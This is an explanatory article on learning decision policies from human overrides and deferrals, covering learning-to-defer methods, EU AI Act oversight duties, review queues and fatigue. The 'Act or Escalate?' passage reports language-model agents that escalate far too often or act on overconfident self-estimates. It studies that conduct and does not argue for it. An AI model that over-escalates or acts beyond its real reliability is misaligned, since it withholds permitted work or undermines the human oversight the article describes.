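# Learning decision policies from human overrides and deferrals in high-risk AI systems

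## Human review, overrides and the data they leave

In human review of AI decisions, a machine-learning system handles most cases on its own and passes some to a person. Banks use this arrangement for loan applications, hospitals for scans and payment companies for suspicious purchases. The reviewer is the person who decides such a case, or who supervises the system and can stop it. When the system leaves a case to the reviewer, this is called a deferral, and the routing rule determines which cases are deferred. With AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, a deferral is usually called an escalation. The reviewer can accept the system's recommendation, which is an approval, or change or reject it, which is an override. In a continuing task such as driving, an override is called a takeover, and the person takes control for a time and then hands it back.

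All of these acts leave records in a database. After some months, the records form a collection of worked examples, most of them on hard cases, and a developer can use them to train a model, called a learned reviewer, to decide such cases itself. How much of the human reviewers' reasoning the model can learn, beyond their verdicts, depends heavily on what was recorded.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, sorts them into three families. In "human overseeing", the machine makes a prediction and the person accepts or replaces it. In "learning to abstain", a separate component assigns each case to either the machine or the person, which then decides it alone. In "learning together", the person and the machine correct each other's reasoning over repeated rounds. Many real arrangements are hybrids. For example,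 a routing rule may pick the cases for review, as in learning to abstain, while the reviewer still sees the machine's recommendation, as in human overseeing. A reviewer can override the machine only when there is a recommendation to replace.

### One loan application, from input to outcome

In an invented example with typical proportions, a lender's model scores 10,000 consumer loan applications. It decides 9,000 alone and defers 1,000 to ten reviewers, who accept its recommendation in 900 cases and override it in 100. On average, each reviewer handles 100 applications and overrides the model in ten. Reviewers therefore override the model on 1% of all applications. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes online fraud detection, where a model processes thousands of purchases a day and human analysts have time to review only a small fraction,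 perhaps 5%, which are the most difficult ones.

One of the lender's thousand deferred files is from a self-employed translator who asks for €12,000 over three years. The model's input is his tax returns, existing debts and payment history, and it estimates an 11% chance of default. The lender grants loans only below 10%, so the recommendation is to decline. The routing rule defers every application that scores between 7% and 13%, so this one goes to a reviewer. She rings the applicant, learns that he has just signed a two-year contract with a publisher, and grants the loan. The lender pays out the money, and the repayments stop in the fourteenth month.

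A record from which anyone could later learn would need roughly these fields:

| Field | The translator's file | Why a learner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as it stood that day | Tax returns, debts, payment history | Later data would include facts that the reviewer never had |
| Model version and score | Version 4; 11% | Reviewers correct different errors in different versions |
| Recommendation shown | Decline | Without it, overrides and approvals look the same |
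| Routing rule and trigger | Score between 7% and 13% | It explains why this file has a human decision and others have none |
| Reviewer and time spent | Reviewer 6; 20 minutes | Reviewers differ, and some approvals are hasty |
| Extra information | Phone call; new contract | Without it, the override looks arbitrary |
| Reviewer's decision | Grant | This is what an imitator copies |
| Stated reason | "Two-year contract signed" | It may separate two overrides that look alike |
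| Action taken | €12,000 paid out | An applicant can refuse an offer, or a manager can reduce it |
| Outcome and its date | Default, month 14 | It is the only later check on the decision |

Compliance guidance covers part of this list. For record-keeping under the EU's AI law, the aai-institute recommends logging inputs and outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and the changes that users make. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route as evidence of real oversight. The loan's outcome is usually stored in a different system, so someone has to link it to the review records.

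Extra information is the hardest field to fill. Punzi and colleagues write the reviewer's choice as a function

$$\rho_H : \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}_M \times \mathcal{Z} \to \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ stands for the features available to the machine, $\mathcal{Y}_M$ for its prediction and $\mathcal{Z}$ for the expertise and information that the person brings. A learned reviewer always has $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}_M$. It has $\mathcal{Z}$ only as far as someone wrote it down, and some of it nobody can write down: Leitão and colleagues point out that people draw on accrued experience and on information that resists any symbolic form. Had reviewer 6 not noted the phone call, the translator's file would show a person granting a loan that the same data, in the next file, led her to refuse.

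Large parts of the table are also empty. The 9,000 applications that the system decided on its own have no reviewer's decision, and refused loans have no repayment history.

### Three different things to predict

From these records a developer can train a model to predict what the reviewer would decide, what the right decision is, or whether the case needs a reviewer at all. Punzi and colleagues write $Y_H$ for the human's label, $Y^*$ for the ground truth (the correct decision or real outcome, whatever the reviewer thought), and $\rho$ for the policy for deferring or rejecting. People easily confuse the three in conversation because they agree in most cases.

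The targets differ on the translator's file. A model of the reviewer should predict "grant", because she granted the loan. A model of the right decision should predict "decline" if the lender measures rightness by repayment, because the translator defaulted. The case did not need a reviewer, in the sense that the machine alone would have refused the loan, whereas the review took twenty minutes and ended in a default. If the translator had repaid, the target for both decision models would have been "grant", and the review would have been worth the time.

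Two of these labels are less reliable than they look. A single default does not prove that the decision to lend was wrong, because a loan with a true default risk of 5% may be sensible at the interest rate charged, and one in twenty such loans will still fail. "The right decision" can therefore mean the one that turned out well or the one that was best given the information available at the time, and no database records the latter.

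The need for a reviewer is even harder to define. A developer could train on the old routing rule, which would label the translator's file "yes" because its score fell inside the band. The label could instead record whether the reviewer changed the answer, which is also "yes", or whether the reviewer improved it, which is "no". Research on learned deferral mostly aims at improvement. Leitão and colleagues explain that people may do no better than the model on a case where it is very uncertain, so their time is better spent on other cases.

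The choice of target also determines what counts as success. Suppose a developer builds a model to predict the reviewers' decisions, and it always repeats the system's recommendation. It matches the reviewers on 900 of the lender's 1,000 deferred files, an agreement rate of 90%, but it reproduces none of their overrides, so its override recall is zero.

### Imitation learning, and why anyone wants a learned reviewer

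Imitation learning means training a model to act as a person did in the same situation. Nobody writes rules for the model and nobody tells it what the person was trying to achieve. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with recorded decisions as the answers. For the lender, it comes down to choosing the parameters $\theta$ of a model $\pi_\theta$ so as to minimise

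$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i, m_i),\, d_i\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of reviewed files, $x_i$ the input of file $i$, $m_i$ the machine's recommendation, $d_i$ the reviewer's decision, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from $d_i$. The training program runs the model on some files, compares its answers with the reviewers' decisions, adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats. The developer sets some files aside to test whether the model's answers also resemble the reviewers' decisions on files it wasn't trained on.

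The formula doesn't include the outcome of the loan, so Reviewer 6's decision on the translator affects the model as much as a decision that turned out well. If the developer replaces $d_i$ with a record of who repaid, the same procedure produces an ordinary credit model, which no longer imitates anyone. Other forms of imitation learning collect new demonstrations from the person or try to infer the goal behind the behaviour. They matter most where one action changes the next situation, as in driving, and much less for separate loan files.

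The most obvious reason to want a learned reviewer is volume. Leitão and colleagues note that relying on human decisions alone is impractical or uneconomic in fraud detection and credit scoring. At twenty minutes a file, the lender's 1,000 deferrals take about 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work for one person. Reviewing all 10,000 files would take more than a year and a half. A model reviews either set in moments, at very little cost per file, and it can respond to an applicant on a Friday evening rather than the following Monday.

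Consistency is the less obvious attraction. The translator's file might have gone to reviewer 3, who distrusts freelance income and would have declined it. A fixed model can give the same file the same answer every time, though that answer may well be wrong.

A model of human reviewers can also be used to fill gaps in training data instead of making decisions. Methods that learn a routing rule usually require a human decision on every training case, including those no human saw. Leitão and colleagues describe a proposal by Mozannar and Sontag to train a model on the cases reviewers did decide and use it to simulate decisions on the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when reviewed and unreviewed cases differ systematically, and they necessarily differ when a rule defers the uncertain cases.

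### "High-risk" in ordinary use and in EU law

In everyday speech, a decision is high-risk if a mistake would hurt someone badly and be hard to undo, so the word can fit a mortgage but not a €200 overdraft. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the label to whole systems, according to their intended purpose. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need a third-party safety assessment. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

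Consumer lending falls into the high-risk category through Annex III. The European Commission's examples of high-risk use include a system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a creditworthiness score to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Annex III makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the fraud analysts' system falls outside the credit category even though its workflow is much like the lender's.

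The European Commission's *Article 6* also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. A lender cannot earn this exemption through human review, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, because human involvement does not affect the classification and oversight is a duty that follows from it. The Commission's examples on public benefits also cover routing. A system that flags applications for a case handler to investigate is high-risk because the flag itself can lead to delay or refusal, whereas a tool that only indicates which official should handle a file is not. A learned reviewer that judged whether consumers get loans would almost certainly be a high-risk system itself and need its own human oversight.

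Article 14 defines that oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
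- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The article neither requires a person to look at every case nor sets an expected rate of overrides, so the lender's 9,000 automatic decisions do not in themselves breach it.

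The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign reviewers with competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. Deployers must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The translator defaulted in month fourteen, so a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record of the override before learning its outcome. Banks may have to keep logs longer, since the Act makes them part of the documentation that financial law already requires. *Article 12*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified a match. It has no such list for lending, so a lender could probably comply without storing any stated reasons.

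As of December 2026, none of these duties binds the lender yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The standards are still mostly missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and one finished standard, on quality management. A private lender whose model is in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if it significantly changes the model's design on or after that date. Adding a learned reviewer might well be such a change.

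## How cases are sent to a human reviewer

The AI Act mostly lets companies choose which cases their reviewers look at. That choice also determines which cases a learned reviewer can train on.

### Fixed triggers

The simplest routing rule is a list of conditions written in advance. A lender might send a reviewer every loan application that is for more than €50,000 or from someone in insolvency proceedings, whatever the model's score. For AI agents, the conditions usually concern money and irreversible damage. A sample policy in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) requires an agent to escalate payments above a set limit and commands that would destroy files. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) adds two examples, permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. In that design, the agent halts until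 a person approves or rejects the action. If nobody answers in time, the action ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's settings.

The law can also require human review. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match, regardless of the system's confidence.

These rules ignore how likely the machine is to be right. A €60,000 loan to a rich borrower who pays on time goes to a reviewer, who will almost certainly approve it, while a doubtful €3,000 loan gets no review. Such rules may be sensible where a single error would be ruinous, and an auditor can check them line by line. But they use up reviewers' time on easy cases and fill the records with approvals that a learning algorithm can learn little from.

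Most practical systems include a measure of uncertainty when deciding which cases to send to a human. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. A developer can calculate the threshold, but the spending limit and the list of irreversible actions are policy choices.

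### Confidence thresholds and the price of a review

C. K. Chow (1957, 1970) studied classifiers that may decline to answer, and how many cases they must decline to avoid a given number of errors. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) restates this "reject option" as a rule. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a constant $c$ for declining, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least $1-c$.

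The derivation takes two lines. Let $p$ be the chance that the machine is right, $c_r$ the cost of a review and $c_e$ the cost of an error. Acting costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average, and deferring costs $c_r$, provided the reviewer always gets it right. Deferring is cheaper when

$$c_r < (1-p)\,c_e, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

Suppose a payment company pays €20 for each review of a suspicious purchase and loses €80 on each wrong decision. A wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, so the system should send a purchase to a reviewer when its confidence is below $1 - 1/4$, or 75%. At 90% confidence, acting without a review costs €8 on average, so a review would waste €12. At 60% confidence, acting costs €32 on average, so a review saves €12. If a cautious manager raised the threshold to 90%, the company would pay €20 to review purchases at 85% confidence,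 where the expected loss is €12.

The threshold rises with the stakes, to 90% at a ratio of 10 and 98% at a ratio of 50. When there are only two possible answers, a model that picks the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so it should never defer at a ratio of 2 or less.

The rule assumes that all errors cost the same, which is false in lending. The translator had an estimated 11% chance of default, so refusing the loan had an 89% chance of turning away someone who would have repaid. Refusing can still be the better decision. A 10% cut-off makes sense if a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, say €8,100 against €900. The expected cost is then €801 for refusing the translator and €891 for granting the loan. The general form of the rule compares the lower of these two expected costs with the cost of a review.

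If a review costs €20, the lender would send nearly every application to its staff under that comparison. An infallible reviewer would be worth consulting on every application with a default risk between about 0.25% and 98%. The lender's actual band runs only from 7% to 13%, which is justified because reviewers cannot foresee defaults and have limited time.

A fallible reviewer lowers the threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works this out for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior one, and the arithmetic carries over to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, the agent should escalate when its own chance of being right falls below

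$$q - \frac{c_r}{c_e} + \frac{\text{cost of finishing the task itself}}{c_e}.$$

With a cost ratio of 4 and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold at the end of a task is 70%. Earlier in the task, the agent still has steps to complete, and their cost favors handing the case over. If the remaining steps cost 5% as much as an error, the threshold returns to 75%.

This formula still uses a single value, $q$, for the reviewer's reliability on every case. Real reviewers are good at some cases and poor at others, and their strengths and weaknesses often differ from the machine's.

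### Learning to defer

Suppose a system handles equal numbers of two types of case. On type A, the model is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 97%. On type B, the model is right 70% of the time and the reviewer only 60%. A rule that defers cases when the model's confidence is below 75% leaves type A to the model and sends type B to the reviewer.

| Who decides | Type A | Type B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
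| Model decides everything | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Reviewer decides everything | 97% | 60% | 78.5% |
| Confidence rule: reviewer gets B | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Reviewer gets A instead | 97% | 70% | 83.5% |

The confidence rule does worse than having no reviewer. It correctly sends the reviewer the cases that the model handles poorly, but the reviewer handles those cases even worse.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give a medical version. A model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so a confidence rule passes these to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its doubts. Their remedy, which they named learning to defer, is to train the model on the errors of the whole system. With $m_i$ for the machine's answer on case $i$, $d_i$ for the reviewer's, $y_i$ for the ground truth, and $s_i = 1$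 if the system defers, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(m_i, y_i) + s_i\,\ell(d_i, y_i)\big].$$

The penalty $\ell$ applies to whichever answer the system used. Chow's setting replaces the reviewer's penalty $\ell(d_i, y_i)$ with a constant, and Madras and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. In the simplest version of their method, a developer takes an existing model's score and learns two cut-offs, like the lender's 7% and 13%, and the system defers when the score falls between them. A more flexible version uses the case itself as well as the score, so it can distinguish type A from type B. Madras and colleagues tested their methods on simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent, because they lacked usable records of real decisions.

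Choosing whether to defer is a yes-or-no step, which the usual training methods handle badly because they work by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag get around this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For a loan, the network gives a score to each of "grant", "decline" and "defer", and converts the scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

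$$-\log p(y) \;-\; \mathbb{1}[d = y]\,\log p(\text{defer}).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a classifier. It applies to every case and is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct answer $y$. The second term is multiplied by 1 if the reviewer's decision $d$ was correct and by 0 if it was wrong. When the reviewer was wrong, only the first term remains, and training moves probability towards the correct answer and away from deferring. When the reviewer was right, both terms apply, and training favours both the correct answer and deferring, whose probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

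If the likeliest answer is right with probability $\eta$ and the reviewer with probability $\alpha$, then over many similar cases the network settles on giving $\eta/(1+\alpha)$ to that answer and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ to deferring. These values are 0.46 and 0.49 on type A, so the system defers, and 0.44 and 0.38 on type B, so it answers by itself. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss leads to the best possible rule, which defers exactly when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model.

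The loss as written omits the cost of a review, which in the example determines whether the system should defer any cases. Deferring type A avoids 7 errors per 100 cases. If an error costs 4 times as much as a review, 100 reviews cost as much as 25 errors, so the system should defer nothing. Deferring type A is worthwhile only if an error costs at least about 14 times as much as a review. Developers can add a cost for each deferral to the loss, and any lender would need to do so.

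If the model is flexible enough to fit all the cases, one could also reach the best rule in stages, by training the model alone, training a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and comparing the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this fails when the model is too simple. In their example, the reviewer is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can separate the classes only with a straight line. Training the model alone produces a line that fits neither group, because it is fitted to both. Joint training with the routing rule can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the model well to the smaller one.

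Joint training can also fail to find a good model and routing rule. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which a linear model and a linear routing rule together make no errors, but every earlier method tested missed this solution. It also proves that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find even a roughly good pair. The paper offers an exact method that works on moderately sized datasets and a new loss function for larger ones.

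All these methods need two labels for each training case: the reviewer's decision and the ground truth. For a chest X-ray, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the ground truth from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the decision from another radiologist. This is expensive, so separate research addresses training with few expert labels. Getting both labels is harder for the lender than for the hospital, because the lender's reviewers never saw 9,000 of the applications. A routing rule trained this way captures where the reviewers tend to be right, but not how they decide.

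### Language models that choose when to escalate

In an AI agent built on a large language model, the model that does the task often also decides whether to send a case to a person, with no separate routing rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how eight models make that choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral.

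The cases came from large sets of recorded human behaviour. The models had to predict whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer rated higher, and whether a hotel guest cancelled. A prediction was correct if it matched what the person had chosen, even if that was not the best choice. A fifth set, used as a side check, contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The six models tested escalated these dilemmas between 68% and 100% of the time.

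In each trial, the model first made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. It then saw this prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most trials the prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. By varying this figure, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

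The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would probably escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, the smaller sibling of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, and the two Qwen models had thresholds of 56% and 81%. A company with a cost ratio of 4 needs a threshold of 75%, so switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano would take it from far too few escalations to too many. These models are no longer the best available, and the numbers will become outdated sooner than the method.

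A second set of trials left out the accuracy figure, so the escalation rate reflected only the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without the figure as it did when the prompt stated 85%, its self-estimate was taken to be 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). Much of the error cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Such errors shift the threshold for acting, so a model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points and aims for 75% will in effect act on anything above 65%.

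DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour by telling two models that a wrong action causes four times the loss of an escalation, letting them reason longer before answering, or doing both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the option with the lower loss.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
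| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor stated costs helped the Qwen model much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the stated costs had little effect until the model could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately, perhaps because its reasoning cannot be switched off completely.

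Training worked far better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. At 80% accuracy, for example, a ratio of 4 gives 0.8, so the model should act, while a ratio of 8 gives 1.6, so it should escalate. They trained on three of the data sets with six cost ratios between 2 and 50. The trained model chose correctly every time in eleven of twelve test combinations of data set and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It made no errors on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

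This near-perfect result depends on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on the two data sets they checked. The model followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A wrong figure rarely changes the answer at very low or very high cost ratios, but at a ratio of 4, where the threshold lies at the edge of that range, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

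So the training taught the model to apply Chow's rule to a number that someone else supplies. Finding that number is the harder part. A company could use its review records to estimate it for each type of case that it sends to reviewers, but not for other types.

### Choosing among several reviewers

The lender has ten reviewers, who are not interchangeable. In principle this changes little. The system estimates each reviewer's chance of being right on the case, and defers to the reviewer with the highest chance if it is higher than the model's own.

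Training such a system is harder than the rule suggests. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss has one "defer" option per reviewer and adds a term for each reviewer who was right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a file all ten reviewers got right then weighs eleven times as much in training as one they all got wrong. The scores for all the options must also add up to 1. If all ten reviewers are right on 97% of type A, the network should give each of them 0.091 and the model's own answer 0.084. This order is correct, but a small estimation error can reverse it.

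One published fix rewards only the reviewer with the highest score among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the others who were right, so a specialist in a rare kind of case may never be sent one. They propose giving each reviewer a separate yes-or-no estimate of whether they are right, which doesn't count toward the shared total. This preserved the rare specialists in their simulations, and it beat the additive loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a standard set of clothing images.

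Staff turnover is a practical problem for any trained router. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) offers a method that doesn't have to be trained for a particular model or set of experts. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the correct one.

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the information she gets. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose the reviewer and an extra source of information together, with a fee for each. Suppose an error costs €80 and a credit report costs €5. Reviewer 6 errs on 15% of a certain type of file, an expected cost of €12, and the report barely helps her. Reviewer 3 errs on 20% without the report but only 8% with it, which brings the expected cost, including the report, to €11.40. The system should therefore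 choose the weaker reviewer and give her the report. For the translator's file, the useful source was a phone call, which the reviewer had to think of herself.

### Limited hours and growing queues

The best reviewer cannot take every case, so Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases that the system may defer. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) give every reviewer and model a target share of the work. They prove that the best assignment sends each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", a fixed handicap that is larger for those in greater demand. With one model and one reviewer who takes 10% of cases, the reviewer gets the 10% where her expected accuracy most exceeds the model's.

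Nobody knows these accuracies at the start, so Wu and colleagues estimate them as results come in. They also keep a running count for each participant, which rises when that participant gets more than the target share of cases. This count serves as the handicap. On noisy photographs sorted by a neural network and a human annotator, the method consistently made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Wu and colleagues assume that the correct answer arrives straight after each decision, but a lender waits months for it.

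The long-run share of cases sent to reviewers also doesn't show whether reviewers can keep up at busy times. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing AI agents, treats human oversight under the AI Act as a queue with measurable waiting times. If the lender's ten reviewers each handle three files an hour, they can clear 30. At 25 arrivals an hour, the queue stays manageable. If someone widens the deferral band and 31 files arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit. Whoever sets the routing rule therefore needs to know the staffing. *SARC* also requires the system to refuse an action if no reviewer can reach it while it is still reversible. Allowing the action by default would remove oversight at the busiest times.

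Online platforms have the most extreme version of this problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures for Facebook in 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically remove posts above one harm score, keep those below a lower score and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed cut-offs don't adjust to changes in volume and staffing. They also object that the cut-offs are based only on the average harm of a type of post, because a type with a moderate average may include a few very harmful posts that only a person would spot. Under their rule, a post goes to review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the harm from delaying the review of other posts. They estimate that harm from the number of similar posts already waiting.

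The confidence threshold for letting the machine act should therefore fall as the review queue lengthens, which *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) calls the backlog rule. If a firm insists on reviewing everything below 90% during a surge, its most serious cases will be delayed behind many moderately doubtful ones.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact threshold for deferring when cases queue for review. The best rule is still to defer when the model's confidence is below 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error), but the cost of review now includes the extra waiting that one more case causes. In the paper's experiments, a review costs a quarter as much as an error, so the threshold would be 75% without a queue. When waiting has a cost and the expert finishes a case in only 35% of rounds, the threshold is at most about 69% and falls as the queue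 grows.

Their system must also estimate how reliable the model is, but it receives the correct answer only for cases it defers, after the expert has reviewed them. If a system acts on its best estimate, a few lucky early results can make the model look reliable, so the system stops deferring and gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which leads to more deferrals until enough answers have come in.

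The benefit of learning when to defer depends on how informative the model's confidence score is. On a set of medical exam questions, two models each gave 20 answers per question, and the level of agreement served as the confidence score. Below full agreement, the score carried almost no information, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A rule that trusted the score as given had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best learning method tested. On two sets of mathematics problems, where the score was informative, trusting it worked about as well as learning. The simulated expert was always right, so these results probably make deferral look better than it would be with an expert who makes mistakes.

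A queue also affects the reviews themselves. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who choose how closely to check each AI draft, knowing that time spent on one delays the rest. As the queue grows, they let more drafts through unchecked. Approvals made during a backlog would then look the same in the records as those made when the queue was short, unless someone had logged the queue length or the time spent on each review.

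Fatigue has a similar effect. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients early in the morning but only 71.70% by late morning. A routing rule trained on average accuracy would send too many cases to tired radiologists and too few to fresh ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule a count of the cases a reviewer has handled in the session and assumes that accuracy first rises with practice and then declines. Mou and colleagues instead use the reviewer's latest verified results, without assuming that accuracy follows a particular pattern.

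Both methods outperformed rules that ignore time, though both teams used simulated reviewers. Mou and colleagues also tested their method with late, wrong and missing feedback, since in practice someone has to verify a decision before the rule can use it. At the lender, verification can take more than a year, which is far too slow to detect that a reviewer is tired on a given morning.

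## What an override or an approval tells a learner

The routing rule determines which cases a person sees, but that person's judgment is often recorded as a single click, and people click the same button for very different reasons. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined 1,243 alerts that advised primary care doctors on blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alerts came from fixed rules, but doctors could still accept or override them. They overrode 59.6%. Some disagreed with the advice ("home BP excellent"), and one was not the patient's regular doctor. Others did not object to the advice and wrote "already discussed" or "done". One doctor was starting treatment at 5 mg, with careful monitoring, because the patient's potassium had been high before.

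The approvals were no easier to interpret. Accepting an alert only put the drug order in a shopping cart, and doctors later signed between 12% and 39% of these orders, depending on the drug and on whether it was new to the patient. In four cases a doctor apparently signed one by mistake. Yet the alerts changed treatment. Doctors who saw them placed orders in line with the advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a group whose alerts stayed hidden. So some doctors probably dismissed an alert and then followed its advice. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists "will adjust the dose as recommended" among the common reasons for overriding.

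A model trained on these clicks alone would count such doctors as opponents of the advice.

### Three clinicians and five types of override

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating overrides as preference data, which are records of a person choosing one option over another. Chatbot developers use such data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare two answers and a model learns from their choices how to score answers. An override has the same form, because the reviewer preferred some alternative to the recommendation.

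Their main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. The system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it independently, so he overrides and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C accepts without much thought, as she does with 95% of recommendations. Only A's decision is good evidence about the drug, though a simple count would show two acceptances and one override.

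Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each of which calls for a change to a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the reviewer overrides | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the system doesn't | The patient admits to skipping a medicine, which is not in the chart | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | An experienced internist rejects the drug because potassium is 5.6 | The value the system gives to each action |
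| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing; leave the record out of the preference data |
| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's sign-off | The system's description of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers | The estimate of that clinician's skill, and perhaps the help on offer |

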